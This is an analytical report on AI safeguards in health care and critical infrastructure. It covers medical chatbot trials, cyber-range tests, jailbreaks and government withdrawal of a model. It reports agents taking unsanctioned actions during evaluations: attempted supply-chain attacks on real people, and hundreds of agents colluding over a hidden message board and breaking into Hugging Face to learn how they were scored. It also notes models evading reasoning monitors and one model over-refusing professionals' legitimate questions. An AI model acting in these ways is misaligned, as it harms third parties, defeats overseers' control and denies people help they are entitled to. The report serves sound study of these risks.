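Patients often come to a chatbot with a mistaken idea, and the chatbot may agree with it. Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) covers another Mount Sinai study, in which models repeated or elaborated on a false medical detail in up to 83% of simulated cases. A short cautionary prompt reduced the rate, as the safety reminder did in the experiment Nordqvist reported. Such prompts are simple and worth using, but many errors remain.

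A more accurate model isn't necessarily harder to mislead. *How User Framing Affects Medical AI Reliability* summarises a 2025 study by Lim and colleagues in which proprietary models initially gave better answers than open-source ones but were swayed more by how users framed their questions.

Illingworth (2026), in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, describes a 60-year-old who wanted to avoid chloride and read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace it. He ate sodium bromide instead of salt for three months and spent three weeks in hospital with hallucinations and paranoia. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre; the top of the normal range is 7.3. One case can't show how common such harm is, and this man had decided to experiment on himself.

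Illingworth put the same question to four chatbots in October 2026, and none repeated the mistake. Illingworth thinks the remaining problem is what the answers leave out. Patients may find an omission harder to spot than a false statement, because they would need to already know what was missing.

Tests on written cases also don't measure whether a patient would supply the right facts and understand the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 people, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Participants read a medical scenario and had to work out what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the others used any source they liked.

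| | Relevant condition identified | Right level of care chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

In the trial, people who used a model did much worse than the model did alone, and no better than people without one. Standard medical exams and tests with simulated patients didn't predict this. The three models tested are old, and a newer one might be better at asking for missing details. But a developer can't show that by testing the model alone, so the trial is a good reason to distrust any claim about patients that relies only on a benchmark.

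### What HealthBench scores

HealthBench is the main health benchmark in OpenAI's system cards. According to TechRound, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to build it from 5,000 realistic conversations, each ending with a question. Doctors wrote a checklist for each conversation, with 48,562 criteria in total. An answer can earn up to ten points on each criterion, or lose points if it could mislead the user. Another model, GPT-4.1, marks the answers. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*, OpenAI's health tests assess qualities including accuracy, safety, communication, completeness and telling people when to seek care.

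| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional (questions from clinicians) | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |

These scores include a correction for length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. On HealthBench Professional, a model loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the correction lowered its score by about 3.5 points. OpenAI revised Astra's results in September 2026 after finding that it had set up the first tests incorrectly.

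Astra's score of 58.3 doesn't mean that 41.7% of its answers were dangerous, because a reply can lose points for being incomplete or badly explained. A dangerous reply can also score well. In a hypothetical checklist for a message about chest pain, telling the patient to call an ambulance might be worth 10 of 40 points. A reply that left this out but earned every other point would score 75%, even though the patient might stay at home as a result.

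The Consensus version is closer to a safety test, because it covers important behaviours that several doctors agreed on. Scores on it have stayed at about 95.5 for three generations of models. OpenAI believes the original HealthBench is near its noise ceiling, the point at which further differences mostly reflect inconsistent marking. OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional instead, where Astra improved most. That test covers how clinicians use models, so progress on it is better evidence about use in a hospital than about use by somebody deciding at home whether to call an ambulance.

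For mental health, OpenAI uses a different test, in which simulated users keep a difficult conversation going. It measures the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's safety policies. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. These tests are more realistic than single questions, but they measure compliance with OpenAI's own rules. Bean and colleagues' trial also gives reason not to treat simulated users as substitutes for real people.

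### Models under supervision

The results are better when clinicians use the model. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that a study with Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, found that clinicians made fewer diagnostic and treatment errors in routine care when they had an assistant based on an OpenAI model. Fewer errors should mean healthier patients, but that is harder to show.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025. It enrolled 9,691 patients under the care of 103 clinical officers, who do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. About half of the officers had a language model in their records system. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the unassisted group. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, the odds of failure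 were 23% lower with the assistant. The confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit.

The study is more reassuring about harm. Reviewers judged that the assistant caused none of the serious adverse events. The upper limit for the increase in the odds of treatment failure was 8%, which is small when only about 2% of treatments fail. By the rule of three, serious harm from the assistant could still affect up to one patient in about 1,600. The researchers conclude that the assistant was safe and that any benefit is probably modest.

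Specialists may benefit more. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial of AMIE, Google's experimental medical system. General cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented statements, in 6.5% of its responses, though they often described them as mild. Examples ranged from an assumption about the patient's sex to a heart-scan finding not explicitly mentioned in the records. The cardiologists caught most of the hallucinations, and doctors working with the model made fewer errors overall.

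The cardiologists probably gained more from a model than Bean's participants did because they knew what to tell it and when to disbelieve it. They also knew they were in a trial, which may have made them more careful than a doctor would be after a year of mostly correct suggestions.

Google has also tested a chatbot with real patients. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* describes a study in *The Lancet* of 98 people at a Boston clinic, who talked to the chatbot up to five days before an appointment. In more than half of cases, the chatbot's suggestions included the diagnosis that doctors eventually confirmed. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the physicians watching the conversations made corrections or additions in up to six of them but never had to stop one for safety reasons.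 With only 98 conversations, the true rate of safety stops could still be about 3%. Google's parent company paid for the study, which had no control group and tested the chatbot only under physician supervision.

People make mistakes too, so these error rates should be compared with theirs. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared triage decisions for about 1,500 children. Nurses chose the correct level of urgency for 53.1%, ChatGPT 4o for 76.1% and Grok 3 for 47.0%. The study counted a decision as correct if it agreed with a physician's, so it doesn't show which decisions led to the best outcomes. Still, a hospital that rejects a model because it is wrong a quarter of the time may be keeping a process that is wrong more often.

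A comparison of nurses and models must also consider the type of error. Two nurses working separately may make different mistakes, but every copy of a model tends to make the same one, so a fault that makes the model underestimate one kind of emergency could affect every hospital using it. A nurse can also look at a child again after an hour.

### Too much caution

False refusals and unnecessary alarms can also harm patients. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 was the hardest model to jailbreak but also the most suspicious. When users said they were professionals, it doubted them, changed the subject or sent them to other sources. The researchers concluded that it couldn't give real professionals useful information. A palliative-care nurse's urgent question about a lethal dose may look much like a question from somebody who wants to cause a death.

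None of these medical studies counted patients harmed by a refusal, so nobody can yet say whether stricter safeguards would save more people than they hurt. The harm is hard to record because a doctor who gets no answer will usually look elsewhere and lose a few minutes, which could matter in an overdose.

Over-triage is another form of excessive caution. If a chatbot sends too many people with minor complaints to hospital, they lose time and money, and patients in real danger may wait longer. A chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department would miss no emergencies in a test, but it would cause these harms. ChatGPT Health missed emergencies and over-triaged other cases in the same test, so its developer couldn't fix both errors just by making it more cautious and would need to make it better at telling urgent cases from minor ones.

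### Four uses, four answers

Safeguards are probably sufficient now for scheduling, billing and routine letters, as long as staff can correct mistakes and the assistant can open only the records it needs. The reason is that someone can usually reverse a wrong bill, not that models are especially good at such work. Medical coding and billing was among the weakest areas in Feier and colleagues' tests, with average scores of around 0.8. Summarising a referral letter doesn't belong in this group, even if the hospital budgets for it as paperwork, because leaving out an allergy can injure someone.

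The evidence is strongest for using models to support clinicians, and this use is reasonable if the clinician sees the original information and has time to disagree. The Kenyan trial found no sign of harm, and the cardiologists made fewer errors with AMIE. However, the measured benefit to patients is small or unproven, so a hospital shouldn't accept much extra risk to get it. The trials also didn't include attackers, so an assistant that reads documents from outside needs containment.

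Whether patients can safely take advice from a chatbot depends on what they use it for. A chatbot can reasonably explain a test result or help somebody prepare questions for an appointment, since a doctor will see the patient anyway. The evidence doesn't support relying on one to decide whether symptoms are an emergency. ChatGPT Health missed about half of the emergencies in its test, and a newer ChatGPT model still underestimated 8% of high-risk lung cases. Many people who ask a chatbot would otherwise search the web or ask a relative, and Bean's participants did no worse with a model than without one. Chatbots may therefore be no more dangerous than what people already do, but this doesn't show that they are safe.

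The evidence is far from sufficient to support autonomous treatment. AMIE's researchers consider it premature to deploy such models without supervision. Utah's acne pilot covers only mild skin treatments, so it is not a counterexample. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one treatment decision in 10,000 causes serious harm would require about three times as many patients as the Kenyan trial enrolled. The model would have to treat all of them without causing serious harm and without a clinician stepping in to correct it.

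## What the evidence from critical infrastructure shows

In health care, much of the harm comes from mistakes models make when nobody is attacking them. The evidence about power, water and other essential services is mostly about attackers, because utilities typically keep language models away from the equipment that does the physical work. It therefore doesn't show whether a power company's engineers can rely on a model safely, which they might be unable to do even if safeguards stop criminals from using the model to break into the company.

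### What the safeguards hold back

One way to judge safeguards against cyber misuse is to switch them off and see what the model can do. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) did this with three OpenAI models, so its results don't show what the public can get those models to do. The target was Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. AISI told each model to gain control of the part of the network used for research and gave it no further guidance.

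| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to withstand attack for much longer. Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but at $168 a run, an attacker can afford to fail and try again.

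As well as applying known tools, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier networks. This is close to one part of OpenAI's definition of Critical capability, which is carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

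Zero Energy was still easier than a well-run company's network in several ways. It was small and lacked the latest security fixes, and AISI had to turn off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons. A configuration mistake let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside world. The network also had no cloud services, which is unusual, so the results may not apply to companies that depend on them. On the other hand, AISI thinks the models could have done better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide.

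The most important difference is that Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security team to investigate alerts. Suppose a team had a 10% chance of noticing the intruder in each hour. A typical GPT-6 Astra run would then go unnoticed about 1% of the time, and a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run about 20% of the time, only because it is faster. The 10% is invented, and a model might have to work more slowly to avoid attention. But faster attacks leave defenders less time to notice them, so a utility can't assume that monitoring will keep working as well as it does now.

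Other testing also suggests that standard protections still matter. Irregular, an outside evaluator, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model found a flaw in a common browser and used it to run its own code. Irregular had disabled one of the browser's protections, so an attack on an ordinary copy would have needed a second flaw.

### Simulated plants

Cooling Tower is AISI's simulation of an industrial control system. No model had completed it when AISI evaluated GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

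Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, and the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The result also depends on how much computing the tester pays for. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, performance on AISI's simulations was still improving when the models reached their computing limit. The successful version was an update of a model Anthropic had announced only the month before. A utility that reassesses its defences only when a company launches a new model could miss an improvement like this.

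Private companies have tested models on industrial equipment too. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the consultancy Booz Allen tested models in an isolated laboratory, where they met every objective in eight scenarios. The models found their way around unfamiliar systems, adapted when something blocked them and moved physical equipment. From a foothold at the edge of the network, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, covers another report, which found that Claude could help plan attacks on programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that water utilities use to run their equipment.

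*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. Three models succeeded in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2% of attempts and the best American one in 5.2%. A low score could mean that a model planned badly or that it refused to help. Because Frenos didn't name the models, outsiders can't compare the scores with what is known about their safeguards.

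A plan is also far short of an attack, and Frenos gave the models information about their targets that a real attacker would have to steal or piece together. CISA warns that network diagrams and equipment lists are highly valuable to attackers for this reason, and advises operators not to share sensitive data with AI models, especially those hosted by outside companies. A utility that uploads its diagrams to a poorly secured office assistant could expose them to attackers.

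These companies sell security services, so they benefit when infrastructure looks vulnerable. AISI has no such incentive, and its results support the same conclusion. Together, the tests are good evidence that the best models can carry out much of an attack on a plant that nobody is actively defending. They are weaker evidence about a plant with alert staff and equipment that can't be reached from the office network.

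### What attackers use now

It is less certain whether safeguards would keep these abilities from an attacker. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them, including when the model was working as an agent. Digital Watch reports that OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but that a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreak for the same model, possibly because of the update, FAR.AI's use of fixed attacks, or both.

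Many real attackers never face the best safeguards. In November 2026, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency largely blames widely available hacking software, which attackers combine with either cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. Such software was reportedly behind an attack that compromised the European Commission. That attack was real rather than simulated, but it hit a government body, not infrastructure such as a power station.

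Attackers can remove the safeguards from an open model. Those who buy access to a closed model through a reseller still have to get past its safeguards, but they are much harder to identify or ban. Account bans are therefore weaker than they appear, and if the developer closes the reseller's account, the attacker can look for another reseller.

The NCSC also found that these attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and that the AI tools didn't let attackers do anything they typically couldn't have done without them. AI mainly made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. In Zero Energy, by contrast, the models devised new techniques. This difference fits the developers' claim that their safeguards keep the most dangerous abilities away from attackers. Another, simpler explanation is that old weaknesses still work and most attackers don't need anything better.

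The rise is recent. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Experts still hadn't seen one in early November, three weeks before the NCSC reported its marked rise. Both accounts can be true if attackers are using AI for attacks they would otherwise have carried out by hand.

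*Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives figures from Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive. The agency handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026, and it believes about three quarters were linked to states. A government can pay experts to break a model's safeguards or run a model of its own, so the figures suggest that infrastructure faces more of the attackers whom safeguards are least likely to stop. However, they cover all cyber incidents, not only those that involved AI.

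The NCSC expects the danger to grow, and its *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports that Horne is particularly concerned about old technology, whose known weaknesses he expects attackers to exploit at scale with AI by 2028.

### Slow repairs and physical damage

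KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install security fixes within hours. Installing fixes that quickly is hard for offices and often unrealistic for industrial plants. Many operators are short of staff and money, and as Sabin points out, testing and upgrading their systems can interrupt services people depend on.

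Suppose an attacker needs 30 days to turn a published software fix into a working attack. An office that installs fixes within three days is safe from that attack, but a water utility that waits 60 days for its next planned shutdown is exposed for 30. If a model cuts the attacker's time to two days, the office is exposed for one day and the utility for 58. These times are invented, but the open-weight model GLM-5.3 has already built working attacks from published fixes for the Firefox browser.

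A utility therefore gains more from the NCSC's other advice, because an old controller's missing fixes matter much less if an attacker has no route to it. This applies containment to the utility's equipment instead of the model, and it works whichever model the attacker uses.

Industrial equipment is also more fragile than office computers. Unexpected traffic or commands can make it malfunction, so even a failed attack may disrupt the service. An attacker's AI agent could cause such a disruption by accident while exploring the network.

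Responding to an attack is also harder in critical infrastructure. An office security team can disconnect a computer it suspects, but disconnecting one that controls a pump might cut off the water, which may be what the attacker wanted. Restoring files from a backup won't repair a damaged turbine or help people who have already drunk contaminated water. Because the operator has fewer ways to limit the damage once a model's safeguards fail, good safeguards matter more here than in an office, and an attack success rate that would be tolerable for office software may be far too high for a plant.

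### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models. Major technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in one month. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*, Martin (2026) reports that Horne credits AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Utilities benefit even if they don't use language models themselves, because much of their software comes from the same suppliers.

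Utilities benefit from fixes only after installing them. If an engineer needed an hour to check each of a thousand fixes, the work would take 25 weeks. Most of the fixes wouldn't apply to any one plant, but someone would still have to work out which ones do. So far, AI has sped up finding flaws more than it has sped up checking and installing fixes.

Zero Energy suggests that a utility could use a model more directly, by running the same kind of test on a copy of its own network and fixing what the model finds. Experts had designed that test network carefully and reviewed it, yet the models found a way through, partly by using an unintended configuration mistake. At $168 for a typical run, the model would cost less than almost any human security test, although building a realistic copy of the utility's network would cost far more. The utility would also need one of the restricted-access programmes,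 since the safeguards on the public versions are meant to block this kind of work.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, nevertheless thinks that AI will help attackers more, because defenders can't yet use it as freely. Martin reports that Chismon expects AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defences struggle to keep up. This is especially plausible in a plant. An attacker loses little if their agent crashes the wrong machine, but a defender's agent that does so may cause the outage it was supposed to prevent. The operator will therefore want a person to approve the agent's actions, which takes time.

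The balance may depend less on the models than on money and staff. Sabin describes new efforts by the White House, AI companies and security organisations to reduce costs for infrastructure operators. If these efforts reach small utilities before attackers have capable open-weight models, the months of delay that safeguards provide will have been useful, though a utility that does nothing in that time will face the same attackers slightly later.

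### Language models inside a utility

Operators themselves use AI quite differently. CISA and its partner agencies placed typical uses on a standard map of an industrial network, which runs from sensors and valves at the bottom to office systems at the top. Near the machinery, operators mostly use predictive models, which are narrower programs that learn from sensor data, for instance to detect a developing fault or estimate when a pump will need maintenance. They typically use language models at the top, where these help with business processes and may analyse data exported from the plant.

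Operators give up very little by following CISA's advice against using language models for safety decisions. Plants already have conventional safety systems that follow fixed logic, which engineers can check in advance. If a device only has to shut a valve when the pressure passes a limit, a language model adds cost and uncertainty without doing the job any better. CISA tells operators to consider whether an established tool would meet their needs before they turn to AI.

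Models have improved a lot since the agencies published this guidance in December 2025, so some of the agencies' reasons may be weaker now. For example, a newer model probably invents fewer readings. Other reasons have little to do with how capable a model is or how well it resists jailbreaks. A model may answer too slowly for equipment that needs a decision within a strict time limit, and its accuracy may fall when the plant changes. Engineers may also be unable to explain one of its decisions to a regulator. CISA considers it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for industrial use.

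Even a model that only gives advice can cause trouble through false alarms. Suppose one reviews 10,000 readings a day, two of them from real faults. If it catches both but wrongly flags 1% of the others, the operator gets about 102 alarms, about 100 of them false. The operator would learn to ignore the alarms, even though the supplier could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy. CISA warns that false alarms distract staff and can lead to needless shutdowns, and it wants operators to compare the number of false alarms with how often real faults occur.

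To guard against wrong advice, CISA recommends training staff to check it against something else, such as another sensor or their own senses. An operator who doubts what an assistant reports about chlorine can test a sample of the water. This is a better check than asking a second model, which could make the same mistake as the first. Plants have many instruments that staff can use to check a model's output, but hospitals often lack an equivalent. For example, a doctor can't easily measure whether a summary has left out an allergy.

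A utility may also acquire AI without deciding to. Some industrial devices now have AI built in, and CISA notes that it may need an internet connection to work. The agencies advise buyers to make suppliers disclose these features and where the models run, and to insist on being able to turn the features off. They also want suppliers to tell customers if they discover the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Without such terms, a utility that keeps its office assistant out of the control network could still connect that network to the internet by replacing a controller.

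Current language models look acceptable for office work and for advice that staff can check against the plant's instruments, as long as data only flows out of the plant. The case for letting them control equipment is much weaker, and stronger safeguards against misuse would do little to improve it.

### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent can move from office work to something more dangerous without being told to. The clearest examples come from tests of cyber abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine evaluation. AISI had given them access to the open internet and turned off some of their safety filters.

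AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action across 122 attempts at two challenges in late July 2026, according to its technical paper, which Willison quotes. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried a supply-chain attack, which involves tampering with software that the target relies on. It set up an account on a code-sharing site and tried to persuade the person in charge of a project to help. These efforts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

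AISI isn't sure how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. That uncertainty matters to a utility, because engineers often test changes on a copy of the plant that is supposed to look like the real one. An agent that mistakes the real plant for the copy could do serious damage without intending to break a rule.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra behaved similarly when AISI tested it in simulations in September. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the model attempted supply-chain attacks on maintainers of open-source software. OpenAI says that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, but Astra could violate them less often than Sol and still commit serious violations.

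Stating the limits explicitly helps some models more than others. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, rules on when to check with the user before acting cut unintended outcomes by more than half for Sol but made little difference for Astra, the newer model. Astra may already avoid most of the mistakes that instructions could prevent. If so, utilities will need another way to deal with the rest.

The best-known case of agents exceeding their authority was the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI was evaluating the cyber abilities of many agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the independent evaluator METR (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem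 to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation. OpenAI says that Astra, which it had not yet released, was not involved.

OpenAI says the safeguards on its publicly available products would have prevented the break-in. This may well be true, in which case the incident is a poor measure of how ChatGPT behaves. But those safeguards don't protect Hugging Face or any other organisation that an agent might attack during a test, because developers have to weaken them to find out what a model can do. As a result, developers' most capable models sometimes run with the least protection. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

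The reply also assumes that the right safeguard would have worked. A classifier for malicious requests might not have found one, because no user had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. The more relevant protection is the monitor that reads an agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI also required Astra to pass tests of its behaviour before staff could use it. However, OpenAI has found that Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their reasoning. This evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors, and the risk seems to be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The finding is a reason not to rely on that monitor alone, but it doesn't show that agents routinely hide what they are doing.

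Containment also failed at OpenAI, where agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate. AISI made a configuration mistake in Zero Energy even though it had experienced security staff and months to prepare. A small water utility is unlikely to do better on its first attempt. It should assume that its barriers have gaps and test them, ideally with an agent on a copy of the network, before it connects an agent to anything important.

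One of the easier barriers to get right is letting data flow only out of the plant. An agent in the office then has no path back to the pumps, even if it ignores its instructions. CISA also recommends that an AI system have its own identity in the plant's logs, separate from those of employees and ordinary machines. Engineers can then tell the agent's actions from a person's. If the utility also gives the agent its own login, engineers can cut it off without locking out the staff who keep the water running.

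## Who judges sufficiency, and what follows a breach

A utility can cut off its own agent, but it can't inspect or repair the safeguards that a developer runs on its own servers. It has to trust someone else, usually the developer, to decide whether those safeguards are good enough and to fix them when they fail. Two breaches in 2026, one of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and one of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, led to very different responses.

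### GPT-5.5 and the unverified repair

OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for cybersecurity. Before releasing the model in spring 2026, the company gave AISI a near-final version and one that refused fewer requests, so that the institute could test both its safeguards and its abilities. GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take an expert 20 hours.

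AISI's experts took six hours to develop the universal jailbreak that got past the model's cyber safeguards. According to the model's system card, OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final setup because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk.

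OpenAI did have other evidence from separate campaigns in which outside red-teamers looked for cyber jailbreaks. The launch version blocked every high-severity jailbreak they had verified. But blocking known jailbreaks doesn't show how long a skilled attacker would need to find a new one. AISI had measured that once, at six hours, and a second attempt would have shown whether the repair helped. If the next jailbreak had taken another six hours, OpenAI would have closed one route and left the defence about as weak as before, whereas 60 hours would have meant the model had become much harder to break.

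OpenAI disclosed all of this itself, which many companies would not have done. But AISI tests models by agreement with their developers and had no power to delay the release. A hospital told that a government institute tested a model should therefore ask whether the testing took place after the last fix.

### Claude Fable 5 and the sudden withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had by then spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic warned that somebody probably would eventually.

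On Thursday evening, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had jailbroken the model. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason to keep quiet. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that night and the next morning.

Accounts from Anthropic and the White House differ about what happened on Friday. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without explaining the threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Both accounts could be partly true, since a company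 that considers a jailbreak trivial might well refuse to withdraw a model over it.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5. Nolan reports that the US government had never used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

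The Commerce Department let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credits Anthropic with taking steps to address the risks. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out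 of line" with it.

Anthropic attributes the episode to Fable 5's wide safety margin, meaning that the safeguards are set to take effect well before a user reaches anything dangerous. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards but came nowhere near real danger. But the law firm Mishcon de Reya argues in *Who pulls the plug* (2026) that a company can't easily describe its model as uniquely dangerous and then dismiss a jailbreak because other models can do the same things.

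Those two claims can both be true if the jailbreak unlocked only ordinary abilities, as Anthropic's comparison with weaker models suggests. But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained, and a more determined attacker might have obtained more. Anthropic says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is reassuring, though it is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view.

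The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. As with GPT-5.5, this shows that the developer blocked a known technique, but it doesn't show that the next one will be hard to find. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so the fix for a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor disrupts legitimate work.

The GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request in the test and caused no interruption, while a much narrower one took Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks, so severity doesn't explain the difference. AISI had found the GPT-5.5 jailbreak before release, which gave OpenAI time to respond. US officials also seem to have been more worried about the model than the jailbreak. One told Axios that other models weren't the same kind of threat because they were less capable than Mythos.

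That reasoning is defensible, since a small gap in a very capable model's safeguards may be more dangerous than a large gap in a weaker model's. But a government that acts on it should be able to say how capable the model and how wide the gap must be to justify a shutdown. There was no agreed scale for this. Anthropic has since proposed one, which also scores how easily someone could obtain a jailbreak and how easily they could turn it into an attack. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low for the ability it unlocked but probably high for ease of use, because it mostly involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

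Any such score depends on who assigns it. SecurityWeek reports that when another researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs hadn't come from the model and that the rest contained only public information. Anthropic may have been right, but it was judging a complaint about its own product.

### What withdrawal means for a hospital or utility

The British MP Al Carns said that UK hospitals had been using Fable 5 when it was shut down, which would have been about 3 a.m. on Saturday there. The disruption was probably small. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) notes that the model had been available for only three days, and Anthropic's other models kept working. The same shutdown after three years of use could be much more disruptive.

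Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise 300 referral letters every working day. The suspension covered 12 working days, so staff would have had to read about 3,600 letters themselves. At five minutes each, that is 300 hours of work at short notice. If the hospital had already reassigned the people who used to read the letters, patients would have waited longer for appointments.

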